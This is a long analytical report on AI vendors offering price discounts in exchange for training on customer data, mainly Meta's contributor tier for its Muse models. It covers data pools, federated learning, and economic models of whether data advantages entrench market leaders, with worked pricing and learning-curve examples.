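# Incentives to pool proprietary data and their effect on concentration in AI markets

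## What is traded when customers share data with an AI vendor

Some companies that sell AI models now charge a customer less if the customer lets them train new models on its data. Meta, for example, offers its coding model at two prices. According to the model's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, the ordinary rate is $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). The rate drops to $0.10 and $0.20 if Meta may use the traffic to improve its products. A company that sends in a billion tokens a month and gets 100 million back would pay $1,675 at the ordinary rate and $120 at the reduced one. Meta therefore gives up roughly $1,555 for the right to train on that month's prompts and answers, though it gives up much less if the customer would never have paid the full price.

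In return, Meta gets proprietary data, which one organisation holds and others cannot freely obtain. Proprietary data includes internal documents, transaction records and logs of how staff use a tool. A coding assistant's log contains the code a programmer was working on, the request, the model's answer and often signs of whether the answer worked. Little of this is on the public internet. AI developers want this kind of data for domain models, which are models built or adapted for one field or task.

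The worry is that such trades will keep the leading firms ahead and in control of the best models for coding, medicine or finance, but the trades could also help latecomers catch up. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) described the coding agent that Meta launched at these prices in August 2026 as the company's first major entry into that market. Meta was therefore a latecomer to coding tools when it offered the steep discount, although it had an enormous business elsewhere.

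### Discounts, sales and pools

Meta's cheap tier is a data-for-discount offer, a bilateral deal in which a vendor gives a customer a lower price, free usage or credits in exchange for the right to train on the customer's data. The customer's daily work generates data for as long as it keeps using the product, and the vendor owns any model trained on that data. The customer has no share in the model and no say over who else may use it.

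In an outright sale of company records, by contrast, the seller doesn't have to use the AI developer's products. An insurer might sell a developer ten years of claims files for cash. The parties negotiate over existing records, and the insurer can sell the same files again unless the contract forbids it. Some buyers acquire the whole company instead. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mentions such acquisitions in the brief *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025).

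In a data pool, several organisations contribute data, or training on their data, to a shared model or dataset. Six banks might build a fraud detector together because each sees only the fraud its own customers suffer. Bargaining is difficult because the members are often competitors, and each would like to benefit from the shared model while contributing little or nothing to it, which economists call free-riding. To discourage free-riding, a pool needs an incentive mechanism, a rule that sets what each member receives (money, access or a better version of the model) according to what it contributes.

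Banks and hospitals often cannot hand customer or patient records to a competitor, and would not want to if they could. Many pools therefore use federated learning, which trains one model across several organisations while the data stays where it is. A coordinator, either a member or an outside firm, sends every member a copy of the current model. Each member trains its copy on its own records. It then returns an update, the list of changes that this training made to the model's internal numbers, and keeps the records. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to members with more records, adds the average to the model, and begins another round. If *w* is one of the model's numbers, *nₖ* the count of records that member *k* holds, *N* the total count and *Δₖ* the change that member *k* reports, then

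new *w* = old *w* + Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × *Δₖ*

Suppose one parameter in a shared model is 2.0. A bank with 300,000 records reports a change of +0.4, and a bank with 100,000 records reports −0.4. Weighted by each bank's share of the records, the average change is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the parameter moves to 2.2. A real model has millions or billions of parameters and needs many rounds of updates. Neither bank sees the other's customer records, but the updates must carry information about those records to be useful, and a prying coordinator can sometimes reconstruct part of the records from them.

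Federated learning lets each participant keep its own data, but it does not determine who owns the finished model or whether a bank that leaves the pool can take a copy.

### How much more data buys

How far any of this matters depends on the learning curve, the relation between the amount of data a model is trained on and its error rate. The examples here and in later sections use one simple curve:

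error = 0.5 × *n*^(−0.25), with *n* in thousands of records

The curve is illustrative. The two constants make the arithmetic easy and describe no actual product.

| Records | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 28.1% |
| 100,000 | 15.8% |
| 1 million | 8.9% |
| 10 million | 5.0% |

Returns diminish quickly. Doubling the data removes about 16% of the errors, and halving the errors takes sixteen times the data. An extra 100,000 records would cut the error rate of a firm that already has 100,000 by 2.5 percentage points, from 15.8% to 13.3%, but would cut that of a firm with a million records by only 0.2 points. Based on accuracy alone, the small firm should be willing to pay about twelve times as much for the extra records. But a firm can earn money from an improvement on every customer it serves, so a leader with more than twelve times as many customers could still outbid the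 small firm.

Diminishing returns can also erode a lead in data less than one might expect, depending partly on what customers ask the model to do. If a leader with a million records and a rival with 100,000 both grow their data tenfold, the gap in their error rates narrows from 6.9 percentage points to 3.9. But if customers want the model to carry out jobs of twenty steps, where every step must succeed and errors strike each step independently, the gap in finished jobs widens from about 12 points to 20. The leader goes from finishing about 16% of jobs to 36%, and the rival from 3% to 16%.

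Pooling can move small firms far along this curve. Ten banks with 100,000 records each would have an error rate of 15.8% separately and 8.9% together, the same as a single firm with a million records. This assumes that all records are equally informative and that none duplicates information in another. It also assumes that more data always improves accuracy, whereas in the main model of *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020), each firm reaches a limit beyond which more customer data teaches it nothing.

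### Nonrival, but excludable

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with an hour on a computer chip. Data is nonrival, because two developers can train on the same claims files at the same time without either getting less out of them. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) build an economic model on this property and conclude that society may gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. They also find that firms may hoard data for fear that a competitor who had it would displace them.

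Companies can hoard data because it is excludable, meaning that they can keep others from using it. Secrecy is often enough, and contracts protect much of the data that secrecy alone does not.

Together, these two properties make exclusivity matter more than the sale itself. Suppose that two vendors hold 100,000 records each and that customers are willing to supply another 100,000. If both vendors get the new records, both reach an error rate of 13.3%. If only one gets them, that vendor reaches 13.3% and the other stays at 15.8%. Exclusivity therefore leaves the other vendor with a worse model without improving the favoured vendor's, and this harms customers who prefer the other vendor for unrelated reasons. In *Consumers should own their data*, a column on the same research, Jones and Tonetti argue that people already give up exclusive rights to their data in partial exchange for Gmail and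 Tesla cars. If drivers could sell their data to several carmakers, a Tesla would cost more, but the fees drivers received could make up the difference.

Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous*, a reply to the paper, objects that the paper's conclusions depend on how it defines data and rivalry. The objection has some merit. Many firms can read the same list of sales leads, but the list is worth much less once they all have it. The use of data is nonrival, but the advantage it gives often is not, and a vendor competing with other vendors is paying for that advantage.

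On paper, a customer who takes the discount gives Meta very little that is exclusive. Under Meta's terms of 5 August 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a third-party archive of companies' terms of service, the customer owns both its inputs and the model's outputs, and Meta receives permission to train on them. The customer can still license its own documents and code to anyone else.

The same terms, however, bar customers from using the outputs to train a model that competes with Meta's unless Meta agrees in writing, whether they pay the full or the reduced price. So customers cannot give a competing developer the model's answers, which make up half of every log. The July version of the terms also barred customers from systematically collecting outputs as training data for competing models. In August Meta widened this to "Outputs or other data", which might cover a log of the customer's own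 prompts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also bar customers from using its services to train competing models.

A more basic obstacle is that no customer can pass on the vendor's full dataset, because each customer holds only its own log and the vendor holds thousands. To build the same collection, a competing vendor would have to make the same deal with thousands of companies or offer a popular discount of its own. One firm can therefore end up with a dataset that no other firm has, even if every customer's permission is non-exclusive.

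The technology does not require customers to share data with the vendor. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what users put into a downloaded copy or what comes out, and from Llama 3.1 onward users may train other models on the outputs if they credit Llama. For Meta's hosted models, data sharing depends on how customers reach them. Since October 2026, Meta's terms have provided that it neither receives nor trains on the content of customers who use an authorised outside cloud platform (ConductAtlas, 2026).

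Jones and Tonetti propose giving consumers property rights in their data, on the theory that consumers will weigh their privacy against the income and sell widely. Business customers might behave differently. A software firm that already owns its inputs may worry less about privacy than about competitors using a model trained on its code. Meta warns in its August terms that a model trained on a customer's content may produce similar or identical content for third parties. It also tells customers not to send anything confidential, including code, through the discounted service, so a company that complies will keep its most valuable material out of the trade.

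### Concentration and entrenchment

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. Competition authorities often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms give 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if the leader in the first example took the smallest firm's customers, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,800.

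A leading firm is entrenched when it keeps its position because rivals cannot catch up, even with an equally good idea or lower costs. Entrenchment and a high concentration index do not always occur together. A market in which a different firm takes 70% of sales each year is highly concentrated but hardly entrenched. If one firm has 30% of sales and seven others have 10% each, the index is only 1,600, but the leader is entrenched if nobody can ever dislodge it. Corrigan asks for markets that are "contestable" as well as competitive, meaning that firms can enter and leave with relative ease.

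A data discount can make a market less concentrated but more entrenched, at least for a time. When a newcomer uses cheap access to take customers from the leader, the concentration index falls. If the logs it collects then give it a lead that nobody can match, the market becomes more entrenched, which a single year's market shares would not show.

### From a discount to a lasting lead

For a data-for-discount offer to entrench a vendor, four things have to be true together:

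1. The discount brings in data that rivals lack.
2. The data improves the vendor's model.
3. The better model wins customers.
4. Rivals cannot obtain a substitute for the data.

If they hold, the new customers bring more data and the process starts again, a loop that people in the industry call the data flywheel. Corrigan says it gives first movers an advantage, and that large technology companies have a head start because they can draw on data from their other businesses. Google is building healthcare tools with data from Fitbit, its maker of fitness trackers, and Amazon is doing so with data from One Medical, its chain of clinics. Neither company has to offer discounted tokens to get this data. A data pool can go through the same steps, with its members in the role of the vendor and firms outside the pool in the role of the vendor's rivals.

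Any of the four conditions can fail. The data may not be scarce, because other vendors offer the same kind of discount or because customers send only their least sensitive work through the discounted tier. It may do little to improve the model if the vendor's returns to more data have already flattened. A better model may not win many customers if buyers choose on price or take whatever comes with the office software they already have. Corrigan treats control over distribution as a separate bottleneck for this reason, and a firm that led because of its distribution would be entrenched for reasons that have little to do with data.

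The availability of substitutes is perhaps the hardest to judge. A rival can buy records, join a pool, or generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. Corrigan notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used synthetic data to train R1, a model that matched American ones on some benchmarks. But in May 2025 he thought it unclear whether synthetic data could replace data that people had labelled. Hagiu and Wright show that an entrant with less data than the leader can still take over a market if it can eventually get more value from what it collects.

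## Vendors' price lists and contracts for customer data

Price lists and contracts are the most direct evidence on whether a discount brings in data that rivals lack, the first of the four conditions. They show what a vendor offers in exchange for a customer's data, which customers it asks, and what it may do with the data afterwards.

### Meta's two prices

Meta came late to selling access to models, as it did to coding tools. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Meta was charging businesses for one of its AI models, Muse Spark, for the first time. The price, which is still the model's standard rate, was roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models, according to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta's standard price was therefore already low when it introduced the cheaper one.

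The cheaper option, which Meta calls the contributor tier, followed on 5 August along with Muse Code, a command-line coding agent. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) covered the launch. Meta kept both prices when it updated the model in September. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide from a company whose software connects programs to many vendors' models, noted that the offer had no end date. LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* (2026) still showed the contributor price as of its last check on 10 November.

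Both tiers run the same model. Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to it, says the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and capabilities are identical and only the commercial terms differ. The cheaper tier has tighter limits, with contributors allowed 100 requests a minute and full-price customers 3,000. According to LiteLLM, Meta applies the limit to a whole team, so a company can't get round it by creating more access keys. In August, Verdent (2026), which sells its own coding tool, also listed a cap on tokens in any five-hour window and availability in "select countries only".

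The request limit matters less for coding than for most other uses. A coding agent might send 50,000 tokens in one request, so 100 requests a minute would carry 5 million tokens. That is plenty for a small team if the five-hour cap allows it. A shop's chatbot that answers 500 short questions a minute would use far fewer tokens, but it could not run on the contributor tier because it would exceed the request limit.

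Customers choose a tier with each request by naming the model, according to *Models*, a page of Meta's developer documentation. Meta gets permission to train on a request and its answer if the customer sends it to "muse-spark-1.2-contributor" rather than "muse-spark-1.2". A company can therefore use the contributor tier for throwaway scripts and keep its trading system out of it. Meta presents the contributor tier as a cheap way to prototype, test integrations and scale up experiments. If customers use it that way, Meta will collect many logs of people starting projects and fewer of people maintaining the large, old systems that businesses depend on.

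Meta has not extended the discount to its best models. As of 6 October, the tier covered only Muse Spark 1.3 and 1.2, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026). Six days later Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed only a standard price for it, $4 for input and $20 for output. This is a little odd if Meta wants the most valuable logs, since customers presumably give the strongest model their hardest work. Perhaps Muse Wonder costs too much to run at a 92% discount. Meta can also get some of those logs through its coding subscriptions.

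### The price of a million tokens

Tunguz (2026), in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*, treats the gap between Meta's two prices as the value of the data. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, assumes 30 input tokens for every output token, a ratio he considers typical of agents. Agents read far more than they write, because they go back over files and their own earlier steps before producing a few lines. At that ratio, a million tokens cost:

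standard: (30 × $1.25 + 1 × $4.25) / 31 = $1.347

contributor: (30 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.20) / 31 = $0.103

The difference is about $1.24. For a company that processes a billion tokens a day, it adds up to about $454,000 a year.

This calculation charges every input token at the full input price, which is unrealistic for an agent. Much of what an agent sends is text that the model read a moment earlier. Vendors save the results of processing that text, which engineers call caching, and charge less when the same text comes round again. Meta charges $0.15 per million cached input tokens on the standard tier and $0.002 on the contributor tier. If 90% of the input is cached, then 27 of every 31 tokens are cached input, 3 are fresh input and 1 is output:

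standard: (27 × $0.15 + 3 × $1.25 + 1 × $4.25) / 31 = $0.389

contributor: (27 × $0.002 + 3 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.20) / 31 = $0.018

Now the difference is only $0.37, and the same company saves about $135,000 a year.

| Input tokens per output token | Cached share of input | Standard | Contributor | Difference per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | $1.52 | $0.11 | $1.41 |
| 30 | None | $1.35 | $0.10 | $1.24 |
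| 30 | 90% | $0.39 | $0.02 | $0.37 |

Meta doesn't necessarily pay less for what it learns when customers use the cache, because cached tokens are repeats, and a second copy of the same file is worth almost nothing as training data. Only 4 of the 31 tokens are fresh, and spreading the discount over those alone gives about $2.87 per million. Leaving aside what the discount is for, the "price of data" could therefore be $0.37 per million or nearly eight times that, depending on which tokens we count as data.

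Tunguz also estimates the market for training data and human labelling at about $10 billion a year, and argues that Meta is buying data for a small fraction of what specialist suppliers charge. The comparison is shaky because those suppliers sell material that people have written or checked to order, while a raw log is full of abandoned attempts and half-explained requests, often with no record of which answers were right. If only one token in a hundred is worth training on, a price of $2.87 per million tokens becomes $287 per million useful tokens, plus the cost of finding them.

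### Why the discount is not the value of the data

A clearing price is one that many buyers and sellers settle on. Tunguz uses the term for $1.24, but Meta alone posted the two prices here. The gap between them also does not measure Meta's loss, because some contributors would never have paid the full price.

Let *s* be the share of contributor traffic that Meta would have sold at full price anyway, and *c* what it costs Meta to serve a million tokens. On the share *s*, Meta gives up the full $1.24. On the rest, it loses only the amount by which its costs exceed the $0.10 it collects:

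cost of the data per million tokens = *s* × $1.24 + (1 − *s*) × (*c* − $0.10)

Suppose that a quarter of the traffic came from customers who would have paid full price. If serving a million tokens costs $0.30, the data costs Meta about $0.46 per million tokens. If serving costs $0.05, the data costs about $0.27. At that same serving cost, if none of the customers would have paid full price, Meta makes a small profit on the traffic and gets the data for free. These serving costs are invented, but for any plausible ones, the cost of the data depends heavily on how much of the traffic would have been bought at full price anyway, which the price list doesn't show.

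Meta might want two prices even if it had no use for the data, because they would allow price discrimination, which is selling the same product at different prices to different customers. The difficulty is stopping customers who would pay more from taking the lower price. Making permission to train a condition of the lower price prevents this fairly well, since a student will accept the condition to save money, while a bank will pay more to avoid it. Meta could therefore attract students with the discount without cutting the bank's bill, and gain from the offer even if it never used the data.

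The discount is also a way for Meta to enter the market. A month before the contributor tier existed, Peers wrote in *Meta Finds a New Way to Spend a Fortune on AI* that Meta's pricing appeared intended to subsidise usage and take share from rivals. Some of the $1.24 is probably a marketing expense for that purpose. Some of it compensates customers for the tier's lower limits, which would justify a lower price even without data sharing.

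A customer's saving from sharing data depends on which model it would otherwise have used. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, pointed out that the contributor price is close to the prices of rivals' cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20 per million input and output tokens and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 and $1.50. At 30 input tokens per output token and without caching, Luna costs about $0.23 per million tokens and Flash-Lite about $0.29. A customer who would otherwise have used Luna therefore saves 13 cents per million tokens by sharing its data with Meta, rather than $1.24. It may also get a better model, but that benefit has no listed price.

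These considerations mostly make $1.24 too high an estimate of what Meta pays. The data could still be worth more than that to Meta, since a buyer can pay much less than it would have been willing to, and economic models give reasons why customers may sell their data cheaply.

### Free tokens, credits and defaults

Other vendors have made similar trades, although Tunguz wrote in September that no other vendor of foundation models was offering developers one so explicit. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free daily tokens to developers who shared their traffic with it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has offered $150 in monthly credits for sharing data.

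A fixed credit should attract small developers but have little effect on large ones. If the permission covers everything a developer sends, $150 in credits is worth $15 per million tokens to a developer who sends 10 million a month, but only 15 cents per million to one who sends a billion. A daily allowance of free tokens has a similar effect, because it covers most of a hobbyist's bill and hardly any of a large company's. Meta discounts every token, so the total saving grows with use. It is the only one of these offers that gives a heavy user much reason to accept, at least until the user reaches the tier's limits.

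Vendors can also get permission to train on customer data without explicitly paying for it, by making permission the default. Muse Code subscriptions cost $5 to $200 a month, and the French site Le Recul's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reported in October that they let Meta train on the subscriber's code by default. Meta's most powerful model, Muse Wonder Full, has no per-token price and comes only with subscriptions that cost $50 or more. A programmer who subscribes to use that model and keeps the default settings therefore pays Meta at least $50 a month and also gives it data. Verdent had passed on early reports from users that Muse Code put new installations on the contributor tier, but it advised readers to confirm this themselves.

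Tunguz thinks subscriptions have always included a hidden payment for data, with AI companies accepting losses on flat-rate consumer plans because the default terms let them train on the conversations. At $1.24 per million tokens, someone who uses 10 million tokens a month would get a subsidy of about $12, and someone who uses 50 million would get about $62. This may be right, but losing money on heavy users is weak evidence for it, because flat-rate pricing can cause such losses even when a company gets no data in return. Gyms with flat-rate memberships, for example, also lose money on the people who come every day.

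### Who shares and who pays for privacy

Most vendors treat individuals and businesses differently. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company does not train on code or prompts that customers send to its coding agent, Claude Code, under commercial terms unless they choose to provide them, for example by joining the Development Partner Program. Consumers choose whether to allow training when they sign up, and those who already had accounts in 2025 had until 8 October of that year to decide. The French developer Mistral trains on what people send to its product Vibe unless they opt out, but it opts enterprise customers out by default.

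| Customer | Does the vendor train on the customer's data? |
|---|---|
| Meta, standard tier | No |
| Meta, contributor tier | Yes, as a condition of the price |
| Meta, Muse Code subscription | Yes, by default |
| Anthropic, consumer | Depends on the setting the user picks |
| Anthropic, business or government | Only if the customer opts in |
| Mistral, Vibe | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Mistral, Vibe Enterprise | No, unless an administrator opts in |

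The data that vendors collect this way therefore comes disproportionately from individuals and small firms. This is less of a handicap in coding than in other fields, because much serious programming happens on personal accounts and in small companies. Hospitals and clearing houses don't run on personal accounts, so a vendor that wants their logs will usually have to negotiate for them. A public discount of 92% may help little, because the people who decide on data sharing there worry more about regulators and patients than about token prices.

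Tunguz attributes the businesses' caution to their service agreements and to compliance standards, which he says require vendors to keep no data and forbid them to train on it. He therefore describes Meta's full price as the price of "zero data retention". But on the standard tier Meta promises not to train on prompts and answers, which is a narrower commitment. A vendor can keep that promise and still store logs for a month to look for abuse. A customer that needs immediate deletion therefore needs a contract that requires it, because paying the higher price does not by itself guarantee it.

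Some of the largest technology companies now use these worries to compete with the leading AI developers. The technology writer Siegler describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have both warned businesses about handing over their data. In Siegler's paraphrase, they argue that customers pay the big AI companies for the privilege of training those companies' models. Siegler considers this fairly overblown because protections against training exist. The defaults for business customers at Anthropic and Mistral support this view, but the warning is much more accurate for Muse Code subscribers.

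### Sales of company records

A company that refuses to let a vendor train on its daily work may still sell its old records. Brokers arrange some of these sales, and some buyers approach companies directly. Google, for example, proposed to buy data from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier.

A company's archives, such as ten years of an airline's emails and maintenance records, show how its staff solved problems before they had AI tools. A coding agent's log shows how a person reacted to what the model did, including where it went wrong, so it is better suited to correcting that model's mistakes. But logs exist only where people already use the model, so archives are the more promising source in fields where a vendor has few customers.

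A sale can also be exclusive, unlike the permission that Meta's contributors give. A developer that buys an archive can pay extra to keep it from competitors, and one such contract could deny them the only good collection of its kind.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the parties seldom publish their contracts. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues looked at 73 public data deals. Most of the value went to the companies that aggregate data and very little to the people who create the data, and many of the terms were opaque. Public deals are also a selective sample, because a publisher that licenses its archive to an AI company has reason to tell its investors, while an insurer has good reason to keep quiet about selling claims files.

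### What the vendor may keep

The wording of a customer's permission to share data determines how much the vendor gets. According to Meta's product page, contributors' data is "used to improve our products", while its developer documentation refers to training future Meta models. The first description is broader and could include studying which features programmers use or what they are building, information that might interest a company that sells them other things.

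Prompts to Muse Spark can include images, video and PDF files. A contributor who asks it to summarise a contract sends Meta the contract, and one who asks about a screenshot sends everything in it, including any other people's names.

Anthropic's consumer setting that permits training on conversations applies to new conversations and to old ones that the user resumes. Users can turn it off at any time to keep later conversations out of training, but a vendor cannot easily remove what a finished model has already learned from earlier ones.

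Who in the customer's organisation can agree to share data also matters. For Mistral's enterprise accounts, an administrator decides. With Meta's API, the decision falls to whoever writes the model's name into the software. LiteLLM's sample configuration lists the two tiers one above the other, differing by a single word, with a comment warning that Meta may train on data sent through the cheaper "contributor" tier. An engineer who picks the wrong line could give away an employer's code. A start-up that builds a product on the contributor tier might also pass its users' messages to Meta and keep the savings, if its agreements with those users allow it.

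### Who accepts the offer

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing the contributor tier (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). This is the best public figure on acceptance, but it could mean 12% or 60%. It also counts coders, while the amount Meta can train on depends on their share of the traffic. Suppose that 30% of coders are contributors. If each sends a tenth as much traffic as a full-price coder, Meta can train on about 4% of the total. If the low price leads each to send three times as much, it can train on 56%. Some contributors may also not have chosen the tier, if reports are right that Muse Code put new users on it automatically.

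Even an exact figure would not settle whether the logs are useful. Meta could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the contributors' logs and one without, and comparing them on real programming tasks. Meta has reason to offer a low price whether or not the data is valuable, so a low price can't replace this test.

The posted terms also don't show where the contributors came from. If they used to pay Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies have lost revenue, as well as logs from customers who had agreed to training. If they are students who would otherwise have used a free tool or none, Meta gets the same logs but its main rivals lose almost nothing.

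## Models of whether more data keeps an incumbent ahead

A vendor that gets data its rivals lack can still lose its lead. To study when this happens, economists use models in which two firms compete for the same customers over many periods and improve their products with what they learn. The results range from near-certain monopoly to an entrant that overtakes an incumbent with far more data. The outcome depends in large part on whether the entrant can use low prices to make up for the data it lacks.

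### Selling below cost to catch up

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant with equal costs set prices in each of an infinite number of periods. A product's value to customers is what it would be worth without any customer data, plus what the firm has added by learning from past customers. The value added by learning grows as the firm serves more customers, until there is nothing left to learn. Customers all have the same tastes, so the firm with the better offer in a given period serves everyone and collects all the data from that period.

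Winning customers today improves the product tomorrow, so a firm may be willing to sell at a loss. The most it will sacrifice is the difference between its future profits if it wins this period and if it loses. Hagiu and Wright work backwards from the point where both firms have finished learning, and find that whichever firm wins the first period wins all the others too. The entrant wins if

entrant's *s* + entrant's *L* ≥ incumbent's *s* + incumbent's *L*

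Here *s* is the product's value without data. *L* is an average of what learning would add in this and every later period if the firm served everyone from now on, with more weight on the earlier periods:

*L* = (1 − *δ*) × (*f*₀ + *δf*₁ + *δ*²*f*₂ + …)

Data adds *f*₀ to the product's value now, *f*₁ next period, and so on. A dollar received next period is worth *δ* dollars today.

Suppose two firms sell coding assistants by the year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Learning adds nothing to a firm's product before it has had customers, $6 per customer after one year of serving the market, and $10 after two years or more. The incumbent already has the full $10, so its *L* is 10. The entrant's is 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.64. The entrant can therefore win if its product is $1.36 better in other respects, even though its lack of data makes it $10 worse in the first year.

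If the entrant's product is $2 better, it sells at $8 below cost in the first year and $2 below cost in the second, then charges $2 above cost from the third year on. The incumbent cannot profitably match this. If both products were free, the entrant would have no way to compensate customers for a poor first year, so it would need to be $10 better.

If the entrant is only $1 better, the incumbent keeps all the customers. They still benefit from the entrant's offer, because the entrant would sell at $5.40 below cost to get the data, and this forces the incumbent to charge $3.60 above cost instead of $9.

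The entrant's chances depend heavily on how long it can wait for profits. If a dollar next year were worth 50 cents today, the entrant would need to be $6 better rather than $1.36 better. Meta can use profits from its other businesses to cover years of losses, while a start-up that needs to show investors a profit soon is closer to the 50-cent case.

In this version of the model, the firm that creates more total value always wins, so an incumbent staying ahead is not a sign of a problem. But customers gain nothing from the winner's further learning, because the winner can raise its price by at least as much as its product improves.

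### Learning from everyone and learning about one customer

Hagiu and Wright also consider data that improves the product only for the customer it came from. A coding assistant that remembers one company's naming rules learns this way, whereas training on contributors' logs can improve the model for everyone.

The entrant needs the same advantage in both cases, but an incumbent that learns about each customer separately can earn much less. Each customer realises that a year with the entrant would give it a better choice later, between two suppliers that know its habits, so the incumbent has to offer a lower price to keep it. In the example where the entrant is $1 better, the incumbent's margin is 36 cents a year instead of $3.60. When firms learn from everyone, one customer's choice has no noticeable effect on how good the entrant's product becomes, so no customer has this reason to insist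 on a lower price.

Hagiu and Wright conclude that a lead built on learning from all customers is easier to defend. A vendor that offers discounts for data is paying for this kind of learning, since it can usually remember a customer's preferences for that customer's benefit without permission to train a general model.

Customers in these simple cases don't need to guess what others will choose, but they do when a firm learns in both ways at once, or when it learns from everyone and improves the product while customers are still using it, as cloud software companies do. Their expectations can protect the incumbent. If the assistant in the example improved within the year, an entrant would need to be only 40 cents better when customers expected one another to take the best deal, but $1.36 better when they expected one another to stay put. Hagiu and Wright argued in *Data-enabled learning*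 (2021), a policy article, that such effects are usually weaker than standard network effects, such as those of a telephone network, and lock customers in less.

### Tipping and connected markets

A market tips when it moves towards monopoly. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, find that markets where firms learn from users will tip from almost any starting point. Their firms compete by investing in quality rather than by cutting prices, and take turns to invest. Users pay nothing, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its market share, as a search engine might from advertising. Raising quality by an amount *x* costs a firm

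*γx*²/2 + *αx*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is its market share in the previous period, *γ* is the general difficulty of innovation and *α* is the importance of user data. If *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, a firm with 70% of the market pays 0.05 to raise quality by 0.2, while its rival with 30% pays 0.09. The leader invests more, gains share and finds the next improvement cheaper still.

Both firms innovate little once the market has tipped. The smaller firm knows that the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost, so it gives up, and the leader then has little reason to spend money on innovation either. The leader's data serves mainly to deter rivals. An entrant with better technology may stay out for the same reason. Unless it can innovate much more cheaply than the incumbent, it has to win more than half the market with its first investment.

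The result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the smaller firm would catch up as the leader approached it. The result is also weaker if products age quickly, because the firm with the better product has more quality to lose. With the same numbers as before, their proof of tipping works only if a product keeps more than about 88% of its quality from one period to the next without new investment. AI models may well lose quality faster than that, depending on how long a period is.

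Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one makes innovation cheaper in the other. Google, for example, received many geographical queries through its search engine before it launched Google Maps, which gave it information that makers of paper maps lacked. Their model can produce what they call a domino effect, in which a firm that becomes dominant enough in one market enters the connected one and may tip that too, then move on to a third.

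A high cost of entry can stop a firm from using its data from one market to dominate one connected market after another. This cost includes obtaining licences and regulators' approval, which is probably a bigger obstacle in medicine and finance than in coding. Firms already in those fields can also raise the cost of entry by improving their products in ways that do not rely on user data.

### A tenfold lead on the learning curve

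Whether quality has an upper limit depends partly on what customers want from the product. If an incumbent with 100,000 records and an entrant with 10,000 each increase their data a hundredfold, the incumbent's error rate on the illustrative learning curve falls from 15.8% to 5.0% and the entrant's falls from 28.1% to 8.9%. The gap shrinks from 12.3 percentage points to 3.9, but the entrant still makes 1.78 times as many errors as the incumbent.

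For a company whose staff check every answer and spend $2 fixing each error, the value of a better model depends on the accuracy gap in percentage points. Per thousand answers, the incumbent's model saves this company $246 compared with the entrant's at first, but only $78 later. The entrant could eventually win its business with a modest price cut. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, quality has an upper limit for this customer, and the entrant catches up.

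The gap also widens with more data, as it does for jobs of twenty steps, when a company leaves the model to work alone until it makes a mistake. The incumbent's model gives 6.3 answers on average, up to and including the first wrong one, and the entrant's gives 3.6. When both have a hundred times as much data, the averages rise to 20 and 11.2. This measure of quality has no upper limit, which is the condition Prüfer and Schottmüller need for tipping.

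Both calculations assume that the incumbent keeps collecting ten times as much data as the entrant. If each firm instead adds a million records, the incumbent's error rate is 8.7% and the entrant's is 8.9%, and the head start hardly matters to either customer. An incumbent therefore needs to keep attracting more data than its rivals, and a large archive will not protect it for long if an entrant can attract as much new data by offering a discount.

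### When users have different tastes

Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, study an entrant that has a better basic product than the incumbent but no data. Both products are free, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, but some users prefer one and some the other for other reasons. Data goes stale, so a firm has to keep attracting users to maintain its stock.

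The outcome depends on how much users benefit from a firm's data. The incumbent gains ground if this benefit is above a threshold, and the entrant gains ground if it is below:

threshold = (entrant's quality advantage ÷ incumbent's initial data) + (strength of users' tastes × share of data that goes stale each period)

In the example that Halaburda and colleagues use for their graphs, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. Their formulas give these market shares for the entrant:

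| Benefit from data | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52% | 55% | 57% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 48% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

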